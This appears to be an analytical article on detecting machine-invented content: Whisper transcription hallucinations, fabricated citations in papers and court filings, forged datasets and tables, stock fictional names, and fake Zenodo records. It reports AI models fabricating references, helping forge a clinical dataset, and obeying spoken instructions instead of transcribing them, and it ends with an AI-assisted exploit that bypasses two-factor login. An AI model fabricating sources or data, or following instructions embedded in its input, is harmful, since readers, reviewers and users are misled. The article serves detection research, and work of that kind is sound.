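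These scores allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. For a check that gives only a yes or a no,

AUROC = 0.5 + (coverage − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

The plain list therefore flagged transcripts with an invention only 7.6 percentage points more often than clean ones. The version that used the correct transcript had a gap of 55.2 points, so it must have flagged at least 55.2% of the transcripts with an invention. The plain list flags everything that version flags and more, so it must also have flagged at least 55.2% of the transcripts with an invention, and at least 47.6% of the clean ones. Its likelihood ratio is at most 1.16.

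At that ratio, a match is almost useless. If 1.4% of transcripts contain an invention, as in Koenecke's tests, a match would raise the chance to only about 1.6%. The phrases covered many of the inventions, but they were nearly as common in accurate transcripts. The same list became useful when the phrases were compared with a record of what the speaker said, which supports the view that only the record can show whether text was invented.

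Both papers on these earnings calls also tested other detectors on Whisper large-v3. The table gives each detector's precision, its coverage (of the transcripts that contain invented content, the share it flags) and its F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage).

| Detector | Needs a correct transcript | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | Yes | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
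| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Yes | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Activations from one decoder layer | No | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Activations from three layers | No | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| Activations throughout the transcript | No | 58.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| Measures of the text | Yes | 54.4% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| Text measures and activations combined | Yes | 71.0% | 65.7% | 68.3% |

The single-layer method, from *Beyond Transcription* (2025), is a probe on Whisper's activations at the moment the transcript ends. Jasiński and colleagues did better by using the activations from every step of the transcript. The text measures include word error rate and similarity in meaning between the output and the correct transcript. Without the correct transcript, the best detector based on text measures had an F1 of only 37.7%.

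These results support part of the uncertainty view. Whisper's activations contain useful information about its inventions, but the ordinary confidence scores that its software calculates were poor signs of them. A classifier that used those scores had an F1 of 23.6%, even though one of them was the model's estimate of how likely it was that there was no speech.

The phrase list was more useful as background for a judge. When Jasiński and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct transcript, its F1 was 49.3%. Adding Whisper's known stock phrases to the prompt raised it to 56.2%, and ten worked examples raised it to 58.7%. Without the correct transcript, F1 fell to 32.8%. So knowing the stock phrases can help a reviewer interpret a mismatch with the correct transcript, but it is a poor substitute for having that transcript.

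In a comparison of a text detector, a language model and an activation detector, all three missed the same 12% of the inventions. Nearly all of these were single words such as "was" or "the".

### What happens when a model learns to avoid the phrases

Developers can train a recogniser to leave silent clips blank, but it may then also omit the phrases it used to invent, even when somebody says them. Zolkepli built a benchmark to measure both problems. Besides audio without speech, it contains 6,267 clips in 83 languages in which a synthetic voice says a phrase from the lexicon. A model passes only if it outputs nothing for the audio without speech and transcribes the spoken phrases.

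A Malay version of Whisper turbo, whose training included audio without speech, shows how far avoiding invented words can conflict with transcribing real speech. It wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 59.5% for turbo. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for turbo and 69.8% for large-v3, and it produced no text for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech. Training on silence can't fully explain these losses, because specialising in Malay had badly damaged the model's other languages and most of the spoken phrases were not in Malay.

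Zolkepli's own training runs are a fairer comparison. In each of 33 set-ups, one version of large-v3 learned from a mixture of speech and audio without speech, and a second learned from the same mixture plus 22,845 clips of a synthetic voice saying a stock phrase. Adding these clips reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 of the 33 pairs and increased the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

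The silence test has only 42 clips. The best model wrote words on one of them (2.4%), compared with 26 (61.9%) before training. It also recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. The table shows the results on the larger set of real voice-free audio.

| Model | Clips with invented words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate on English audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 100% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
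| Malay version of turbo | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Large-v3, trained without spoken stock phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Large-v3, trained with them | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The last two rows, a matched pair, are one of the two exceptions to the general pattern. The version without spoken stock phrases invented less, but it lost many real phrases. The other version still wrote words on nearly half of the voice-free clips. Zolkepli also found many of these clips by looking for cases where large-v3 failed, so large-v3's rate of 99.9% is largely a result of the selection.

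The experiment doesn't show whether the stock phrases themselves made the difference, because the extra clips also gave the model more speech in more languages and reduced the share of blank clips in its training from 77% to 47%. Adding an equal number of clips with other phrases would have been a useful control. Still, fewer blank examples should make a model more likely to write, and most of these models wrote less on audio without voices. They had plausibly learned to distinguish speech from silence, rather than simply becoming less likely to write.

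Training on noise alone does not always cause obvious damage. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) changed only three small parts of each decoder layer, using recordings of noise with blank transcripts. According to Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, the paper reported invented text on 15.5% of city sounds and a word error rate of 2.2% on clear audiobooks. But audiobooks seldom contain phrases like "thanks for watching", so this test would hardly show whether the model had stopped transcribing them when they are spoken.

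Changing Whisper's activations while it runs also reduces invented text but makes the model handle real speech less well. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut the rate at which large-v3 invented text on non-speech clips from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduced the rate to an average of 0.85% by removing a few directions from the activations, but the model then rejected 10.5% of clear audiobook clips as silence. When they made the change only for clips that Whisper had already rated as likely to be silent, the average was 4.1% and the model rejected 2.9% of the clear clips.

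### What carries over to text models

The same mechanism should apply to text models, which also learn from many pages that share the same filler. Context also seems to affect what Whisper adds. During silence, it often inserts a thank-you for watching, while in a business call it is more likely to insert "okay". Stock values should therefore be most common where a text model has the least information, such as an empty field or a missing file.

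The coverage figures do not apply to other kinds of invented content. Most inventions in these transcripts were short, and a recogniser that adds one word has far fewer plausible choices than a model that makes up a reference or a table of measurements. The 55% figure for the ten most common phrases is therefore a poor guide to how many false citations would contain a stock name.

A voice detector can establish that audio contains no speech to transcribe, without any information about what a speaker might have said. Text also has no equivalent of this tool, so a reader must look for the publication to check whether a reference is real.

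Newer speech recognisers may make different errors from Whisper. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two models that combine speech recognition with a general language model, and found invented content in up to 20% of outputs on noisy telephone calls. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports that models of this type can also translate speech they should transcribe, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. The wording of these errors depends on what the speaker said, so a list of phrases Whisper often invents would seldom match it.

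## Citations and data tables: how much invention carries a stock value

A false reference needs authors, a title, a journal or conference, and a year, and the paper's subject suggests plausible values for each. Stock values should therefore be rarer in references than in speech transcripts, and the few available counts are consistent with this.

### A count from one conference

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. It reported 100 wholly or partly invented citations in 53 papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified each of these citations by a main fault and a secondary one.

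| Category | Main fault | Secondary fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: nothing matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption: real and invented details mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking: a valid identifier leads to a different work | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder: an unfilled template or unfinished identifier | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination: an invented title that suits the field | 1 | 63 |

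One of the two clearest placeholders had "Firstname Lastname and Others" as its authors and a note that a web address or a number on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, was "to be updated". Including the four secondary cases, six of the 100 citations contained a placeholder.

That figure may undercount stock values, because Ansari classified a citation to "John Smith and Jane Doe" as total fabrication, although any list of stock names would include both. Another citation in that category named "J. Smith and A. Patel". Adding "J. Smith" to a list would catch slightly more invented citations but wrongly flag many more real ones, because many researchers publish under that name.

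Ansari did all the coding alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Finding six in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 12%, and the real uncertainty is larger because 13 of the citations came from a single paper.

Models may write placeholders more often than these published citations suggest, because an author who notices "Firstname Lastname" in a bibliography will probably fix it. Reviewers and editors seem to remove few false references of any kind. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. It is unknown how many invented references authors had removed before posting their preprints, and obvious filler is the easiest kind to spot.

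Besides having low coverage, a list of placeholders can flag more genuine references than invented ones, because invented references are rare in published papers. At about 39 references per paper, the 4,841 NeurIPS papers contain roughly 190,000, so the 100 invented ones are about one in 1,900. If a list caught six of them and wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false flags, for a precision of 24%. The phrase "Firstname Lastname" would produce far fewer false flags, since it is hardly anyone's real name. Ansari also treats "to appear" as a placeholder, but its precision would be much lower because honest authors use it for papers that a journal has accepted but not yet printed.

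### What models write before anyone edits it

Testing raw model output avoids survivorship bias. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time.

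The team tested whether inventions repeat, though it did not count stock values. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication from a published paper. The models' titles bore little resemblance to those fabrications (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched. A list of known false references would therefore have caught almost none of the new ones.

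Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *GhostCite*, where they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references were invalid, ranging from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Real references were more stable across repeated requests, with average scores of up to 0.58, compared with at most 0.23 for invented ones. The titles that recurred most belonged to famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a method for analysing images. Repetition is therefore mild evidence that a cited work exists, which supports the uncertainty view over the list view.

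In that experiment, the publication year was a better warning sign than any name. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.75% among those dated 2025, a year with little coverage in most of the models' training data. A recent date is a much weaker sign in a finished paper, because good authors also cite recent work.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that under one set of instructions, models often left out the DOI, a permanent code for a publication, or wrote "n/a" instead. But a missing DOI is normal, at least in the four computing conferences that Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo examined in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), where the vast majority of references had neither a DOI nor an arXiv number. They also found 38 references with invented or substantially reworded titles in 13 of 353 papers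 from 2025, and none in the 2021 papers.

Stock names appear in published references. Xu and colleagues found a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cited an apparently nonexistent study of source code watermarks by "Alex Brown and James Wilson". İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, read the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and judged 13 of 9,012 references to be fabricated. Two of the 13 credited real AI systems to pairs of generic names, George Smith and Lisa Huang in one and Peter Johnson and Emily Davis in the other. A third listed "The AI Guy" as its author. The two generic pairs account for 15% of the fabricated references, but both came from the same survey, so they amount to little more than one case.

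Invented references may typically name a famous researcher in the right discipline as the author. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers credited in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable genuine references. Checking citations against a list of such names would therefore also flag the central genuine references in any good bibliography.

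The same team estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They compared the rate of untraceable references with the rate before ChatGPT, then extended the August trend to the end of the year. This method estimates a total without identifying which references are false, so it cannot show how many contain a stock value.

### Why a working link proves little

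Ansari found that a third of the NeurIPS citations had a valid identifier that led to a different work, as either the main or the secondary fault. One cited "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" with an arXiv number that belongs to another paper by other authors. A reader who clicks the link sees a real paper and may look no further.

A model can produce a real paper's number by chance. arXiv numbers its papers in sequence within each month, so a made-up number with a plausible month usually matches a paper. PubMed, the main index of medical research, also gives its records serial numbers. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. In 12% of all responses, the title was real but no identifier led to it.

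These numbers look like any others, so a list of stock values can't catch them unless they resemble filler. Even a number that resembles filler may be genuine. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) show a false reference to "Y. Zhang and Others" with an arXiv number ending in 12345, which belongs to a real paper by someone else. A search for 12345 would find the false reference, but it would also flag correct citations of the real paper.

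A reference with a wrong identifier can still cite a real work. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that the chatbot gave for orthopaedic guidelines. The PubMed number was wrong in 1,020 of them, but only 195 references were fabricated, so at least 825 of those with wrong numbers cited real works.

### How a full lookup works

A proper check has to establish that the authors, title and identifier all belong to the same work. İlter describes a procedure that does most of this automatically:

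1. The program looks up the DOI and compares the title registered for it with the cited title. A similarity of at least 85% confirms the reference, while one below 50% suggests that the DOI belongs to another work.
2. If the DOI settles nothing, the program does the same with the arXiv number. It also tries the title of the paper's first version, because authors sometimes rename their papers.
3. If neither identifier confirms the reference, the program searches two open catalogues, Crossref and OpenAlex.
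4. It records "not found" only if every search worked and no title was at least 50% similar. If a search failed, it records "not checked".
5. For doubtful cases, it searches again and compares the surnames of the first three authors. A person then reviews the results.

Similarity here depends on the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. Sakai and colleagues, for example, use

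similarity = 1 − (changes ÷ length of the longer title)

so eight changes in a title of 80 characters give 90%. This tolerates misprints, but a false title modelled on a real one can also score well.

İlter's program confirmed 8,645 of 9,281 references and sent 326 to manual review, which found the 13 fabrications. The program had labeled eight of the 13 "partial matches" because their titles resembled real ones. The author comparison flagged only two of the nine that mixed real and invented details. Two references had the correct arXiv number for the work they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Checking whether the link led to a paper on the right subject would not have caught that error.

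Manual review has weaknesses too. An AI assistant, Claude, helped to prepare the verdicts, İlter reviewed them, and no second person checked them independently.

Automatic lookup can also produce many false alarms. In the first version of the study, İlter reported that 17% of citations in the same surveys could not be traced. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces sometimes joined a DOI to the text after it, and it treated the resulting string as an invented identifier. The new program confirmed that 652 of the 939 citations first labelled phantoms were real works, and none of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications.

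The reliability of a lookup's flags depends on the share of references that are false, just as it does for a list. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the raw model references that their software had flagged as invalid, and 98% were. In 56,381 published papers, only 739 of the software's 2,530 flags (29%) were correct. Half of the raw references were false, compared with about three in 10,000 of the published ones, and errors in reading PDFs added more false flags. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month separating the correct flags from the false ones.

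Several unmatched references in the same paper are much stronger evidence of invention than one. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and reviewed every paper with an unmatched reference. Only 5% of the papers with one unmatched reference contained a false reference. The share was 61% for papers with four and 100% for papers with nine or more. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the papers that have the most unmatched references, whatever names appear in those references.

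Asking a chatbot to check references may not help. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references with web search on, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average. The researchers note their setting may not have activated each company's full search tools, so the result could understate how well those products perform.

### Citations inherited from someone else's mistake

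One of the false NeurIPS citations credited "Neuralrgb-d", a supposed paper on estimating depth from images, to Z. Zhu and others. Ansari found an identical reference in the first version of a preprint about mapping the inside of the body with an endoscope. The reference was later corrected. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint and repeated it.

If so, the model copied a falsehood rather than confabulating. But the NeurIPS authors could also have copied the reference themselves, and the citation doesn't show which happened. The low overlap between new and earlier fabrications in the biomedical tests suggests that models rarely repeat published fabrications. People certainly copy errors. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a real paper on image recognition, in 16 papers, and traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a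 website that hosts conference papers and their reviews.

Copying also makes it less reliable to look up a reference, because false references get into the databases that people use to check them. Sakai and colleagues found that a non-existent paper on attacking chatbots had its own entry in Google Scholar and had been cited by other papers. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a false reference could pass once enough people had copied it. Bienz and colleagues could not find one cited article in the journal or proceedings named, but a draft with the same title and empty figures was on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. A check should therefore end at the publisher's page or the paper itself.

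### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers also submitted a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a name that doesn't look like filler. Its citation's volume and page number led to a different, real decision, just as the hijacked arXiv numbers led to real papers.

Stock names are probably a less reliable sign of invention in court filings than in scientific papers, because many real cases involve a Smith or a Jones, and American courts use John Doe and Jane Doe for parties whose names are secret or unknown. A case number such as 12345 is more suspicious, but a real case may have it. The scholarly audits did not cover legal citations, so the NeurIPS figure of six in 100 should not be applied to them.

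False citations to published court decisions seem easier to detect than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They argue that false references are harder to detect in legal filings because law lacks the indexes that science has. But a citation to a published decision includes a court, a date and usually a volume and page, so a clerk can look up the decision and compare the parties' names. Checking whether the decision supports the lawyer's argument takes much longer, as it does with a scientific paper.

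### Numbers in an invented dataset

Evidence that a dataset is invented has to come from the pattern across many entries. Chatbots' preference for 7 and 42 is little help, because a single 42 in a column of ages could easily be real.

Final digits are one place to look. Among the ages of a varied group of adults, each final digit should appear in roughly 10% of entries. Out of 300 ages, about 60 should therefore end in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of

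√(300 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 6.9

If 90 of them did, the excess would be more than four standard deviations, which chance would very rarely produce.

In 2023, researchers in Italy demonstrated the danger of invented data by using GPT-4 and its data-analysis tool to create a fake clinical dataset that favoured one type of cornea transplant over another. At the request of *Nature*, two biostatisticians at the University of Manchester screened the data and found signs of fabrication. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8, many patients' recorded sex didn't fit their first names, and measurements before and after surgery showed no correlation.

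The missing correlation is the most telling of these problems, because a patient's eyesight before an operation is normally related to their eyesight afterwards. Each value could look ordinary even if that relationship was wrong. However, these tests expose poor fabrication by a person just as well, and a forger who knows about them can ask for data with evenly distributed final digits and realistic correlations.

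### TAB-AUDIT and tables that are too tidy

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for such patterns in the results tables of research papers. They collected 1,012 recent papers on language technology and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones. To make the fakes realistic, they gave the model abstracts of related papers and a template with the usual sections. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did only moderately better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.66.

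The method's central idea is that a model can easily imitate the headings and row labels of a table but has more trouble with the numbers. The researchers measured how predictable each part was to a second language model, which they called the observer. Perplexity, the measure they used, is

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the observer gave to each token. If it gave every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. They calculated this once for the table's text with the numbers masked and once for the digits alone. With d as the perplexity of the digits minus that of the text,

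mismatch = sign of d × log(1 + |d|)

A high value means that the numbers are surprising compared with an otherwise conventional table.

They added simpler measures, including the number of rows and columns, and took the median of each measure across a paper's tables. On average, the most common number made up 11% of the values in a genuine table and between 20% and 23% in tables invented by three models. Real experiments tend to give less orderly results, and values only rose or only fell in 19% of the columns in genuine tables, compared with between 42% and 56% in the invented ones.

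The researchers set the alarm threshold to flag about 5% of genuine papers. They also tested the method on 197 fake papers written by a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 203 genuine ones. The first three rows below come from a simpler classifier than the last two.

| Signs used | Fake papers written by | AUROC | Fake papers caught | Genuine papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch only, GPT-2 as observer | GPT-4o | 0.637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
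| Mismatch only, Qwen as observer | GPT-4o | 0.794 | 21.0% | 5.4% |
| Table structure only | GPT-4o | 0.963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| All signs | GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| All signs | GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

In the third row, table structure alone, with no information about whether the numbers were plausible, did almost as well as all the signs together. GPT-4o had written every fake paper from the same template, so the classifier may mainly have learned what those papers' tables look like. The test also included no papers in which a machine had formatted genuine results, so it can't show whether the method detects invented data or just machine-made tables.

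Using all the signs, the method had a likelihood ratio of about 17 for papers by GPT-4o but only 4 for those by GPT-5.2. If 10 of 1,000 submitted papers were fake, it would wrongly flag about 53 genuine ones. It would catch about nine of the fakes if GPT-4o wrote them, for a precision of 15%, but only about two if GPT-5.2 did, for a precision of 4%.

The false alarm rate may also differ between collections. Huang and colleagues applied the method to 1,469 papers from a major language-technology conference. A 5% rate would have meant about 73 false alarms, but the method flagged only 17 papers. Nobody knows whether any of the 17 contain invented data, and the researchers treat the flags only as a way to choose papers for manual review.

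An exact stock value is easier to check for than these statistical signs. Anyone can search for "Firstname Lastname" without training a classifier, and a single match justifies a closer look. Statistical signs require a whole table or dataset and a threshold that suits the collection, but they can reveal inventions in which every value looks normal. Most of the false references and all of the fake tables described here would have passed a search for obvious placeholders or were never tested with one. An editor who suspects a table can ask the authors for the raw data and the code that produced the results, then recalculate the numbers.

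## Invented people and attack code: false, or only machine-written?

A stock name on a staff page may show that a chatbot wrote the page, but the person could still exist, or the page could come from a novel. Similarly, attack code full of machine-written comments can exploit a real flaw. In several recent cases, investigators checked the content as well as the style.

### Asking models for fictional experts

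Brzozowski and Chung measured recurring names with three sets of 30 prompts, which asked for one, two or three invented people. One prompt was "Invent a researcher character who studies infectious diseases." Others asked for a press release, a speaker's biography or just a name and a field. The table shows the results for nine versions of Claude, in order of release.

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, when asked for one person | Elena Vasquez, when asked for two | Vasquez and Marcus Chen together |
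|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66% | 60% | 23% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30% | 37% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23% | 27% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The 66% for Sonnet 4 is 20 answers out of 30, although the paper elsewhere gives the rate as 73%. With only 30 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. The drop to three answers for Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance, but the rise from two for Sonnet 4.5 to seven for Haiku 4.5 could be chance. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the overall decline as deliberate suppression by the developer, but new training data could have had the same effect, and the rates did not fall steadily.

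They also argue that models choose names as a set, but their figures support this only moderately. Sonnet 4 used Marcus Chen in 30% of its answers and the other name in 60%, so if the two were independent, they would appear together in 18%. The actual rate was 23%, a difference of one or two answers. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions, with 26 joint appearances where independence predicts about 13.

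Gemini 2.5 Flash paired the names Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers. No GPT model used Elara Voss in more than 23% of its answers, and that name was not regularly paired with another.

The name a model defaults to also depends on the request. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen in all 100 attempts. In their own 30 requests for a single expert, the same version never used that name. A list of default names based on one kind of request may therefore miss the defaults for other kinds.

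The prompts asked for made-up people, so these rates may not apply when someone asks for a real expert and the model doesn't know of one.

### Searching the web for the names

Brzozowski and Chung next used the names as search terms. Of 515 web pages they collected for the Claude pair, 460 had both names in the title or description. This share is weak evidence of how common the pair is online, since most of the searches included both names.

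The researchers used the names to find suspicious pages, but they needed other evidence to show that a page was false. On the website of a Toronto therapy practice, three recurring names appeared as staff, with portraits that loaded directly from Unsplash, a library of free stock photographs. The researchers call this proof of fabrication. It proves that the portraits are not genuine staff photographs, but a careless real practice could also use stock pictures. Two of the three were presented as registered psychologists, so checking the regulator's register would have been more direct.

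Brzozowski and Chung searched ResearchGate for pages that contained two of the surnames Vasquez, Chen, Okafor, Thorne, Petrova and Voss. As a control, they repeated the search with Ramirez, Liu, Eze, Fletcher, Ivanova and Weber, which come from similar regions but have no known link to chatbots. Pages with the control surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month from 2024 to 2026. Those with the chatbot surnames started at a similar level, jumped in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026.

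The comparison wasn't quite fair, because by default the researchers collected three pages of search results for each query about the chatbot names but only one for each control query. A deeper search would find more pages, but that doesn't easily explain why the increase began so suddenly.

All six surnames rose at the same time, even though the models that favour them came out at different times. This weakens the paper's claim that a name can date a text to the period when a particular model was in use. It is also hard to tell from a name which model wrote a text. One paper about farmers' access to markets listed both Aris Thorne, a Gemini default, and Elena Vasquez, a Claude default, as authors. The researchers first noticed Elena Rodriguez, an older Claude favourite, in the output of models trained on Claude's text.

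### The Zenodo records

The largest case in the study concerns Zenodo, a repository that the physics laboratory CERN runs. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and receive a genuine DOI. Among the academic pages that the names had led them to, Brzozowski and Chung noticed two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They searched Zenodo for those titles and found 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. To test the other 1,655, the researchers made three checks:

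1. They looked up both titles in Crossref, the catalogue in which publishers register their papers, and found no exact match.
2. They compared dates. Uploaders had entered publication dates from 2020 to 2023. DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, records the time of registration on its own server, where an uploader can't change it. For 99% of the records, that time fell in March or April 2026.
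3. They looked for a link to the publisher's version, which authors normally include when they upload a published paper. None of the 1,655 records had one.

Several facts together are strong evidence that the stated journals and dates were false. Both supposed journals had websites, with DOIs that no authority had registered and an ISSN (a journal's identification number) that belongs to *Functional Materials*, an established Chinese journal. The dates and missing Crossref entries add to this evidence, but neither is conclusive alone, since a researcher may honestly upload a 2021 paper in 2026 and some small journals never register with Crossref. These facts don't show whether a machine wrote every paper, and Brzozowski and Chung did not test the scientific claims.

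A list of stock names would have found few of these records. Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author, appeared on only 77 of the 1,655 papers (4.7%). The next four were Liam Chen (74 papers), Sofia Jensen (48), Sofia Rodriguez (40) and Julian Styles (39). None of these four was a default in the researchers' tests, so nobody could have known to list them before finding them. All five names together cover at most 17% of the records.

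Brzozowski and Chung point out that Vasquez came first in a collection they gathered without searching for her name. That supports a link with Claude, but the collection wasn't fully independent because they took the journal titles from pages that contained the recurring names.

The pace of uploading was another sign of automation. Zenodo had received one or two such records a month through 2025, then 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April. (These two figures add up to slightly more than the total, so at least one must be slightly wrong.) By May, the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the papers, but any service that collects DataCite's records could still import them.

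### Real namesakes and borrowed identities

Brzozowski and Chung accept that some of the names may belong to real researchers. One ResearchGate profile in their study listed 35 papers on subjects as unrelated as software security and oil refineries, and several had recurring names as co-authors. The publication list looks fabricated, but ResearchGate had verified the owner's email address at a Nigerian university, so someone controls that address and may really have the name on the profile.

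Looking for two names together lowers the risk of accusing a real person who happens to share one of them. If each name appears on one genuine staff page in 10,000, and the names occur independently, both would appear on one genuine page in 100 million. The pair is much stronger evidence of machine writing than either name alone, as long as models still produce the two together. Sonnet 4.6 never did in 30 attempts.

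A false claim can also use a real person's name. 404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* describes Research Gold, a website that sold reviews of medical literature. Its team page named Dr. Elena Vasquez as founder and listed seven colleagues. The reporter found no trace of anyone with these names and careers, and the portraits looked AI-generated. Another page listed real specialists with their LinkedIn photographs. One of them, Jenny Berrio, told the reporter she had no connection with the company and had never agreed to appear.

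A list of stock names would have flagged Vasquez but not Berrio. A web search would not have flagged Berrio either, because she is a real scientist in the right field. The false claim was about her job, so someone had to ask her about it.

An invented name can also give a rumour an apparent source. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* recalls a Facebook rumour about Alex Pretti, a nurse whom US Border Patrol agents killed in January 2026. In the rumour, an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez" said his employer had dismissed him for misconduct. The fact-checking site Snopes reported that the statement was false and that no such director existed. The name was a reason to check the rumour, but it could not establish whether Pretti had lost his job, because a real director could have made a false accusation and someone could have invented a source for a true one.

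### Fiction and website templates

In fiction, a recurring name can be good evidence of machine writing and no evidence at all of falsehood. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. The researchers calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

chance of a match = Σ c(c − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

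where N is the number of named characters, c is the number with a particular name, and the sum runs over all names. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the rest have different names, the result is 12 ÷ 90, or about 13%. Under ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%. The favourites differed by model and language, and banning them only made other names recur.

An author's biography, unlike a story, is supposed to be true. Brzozowski and Chung found a pen name with 88 books on Amazon, including a series whose heroes are Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and judged that the author's biography was also machine-written. Pen names are long accepted, but a biography that gives the author a false degree or career would mislead readers, whether a person or a model wrote it.

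The same names also appear in website templates, which are used by people who may never have used a chatbot. Brzozowski and Chung found a template with sample customer reviews by Elena Vasquez, "Brand Strategist", and other familiar names. A designer who buys the template knows that these are placeholders. If a business publishes the page without replacing them, the reviews become false, even though the owner didn't use AI to generate them.

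### An exploit with an invented score

Attack code can contain an invented detail and still work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that criminals planned to use in a mass attack. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone.

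Google's analysts had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, though not Google's own Gemini. They based this on the script's style:

- It had many explanatory comments of the kind found in tutorials.
- Its layout was as tidy as a textbook example, with detailed help menus and a neat block of code for coloured text.
- One comment gave a severity score that the analysts judged to be hallucinated. Such scores run from 0 to 10 and come from a standard formula, with inputs such as whether an attacker needs a password.

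These signs are reasonable evidence of machine writing, especially in combination. Their strength is hard to judge because Google gave no figures for how often human programmers write exploits in this style. Programmers who publish tools for teaching or security testing also have good reason to include clear comments and help menus. Google did not name the affected tool, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

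The style also can't show whether a person or a model found the flaw. Google says in its report that it has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. However, according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. A person could have found it and asked a model to write the script, which would contain the same comments.

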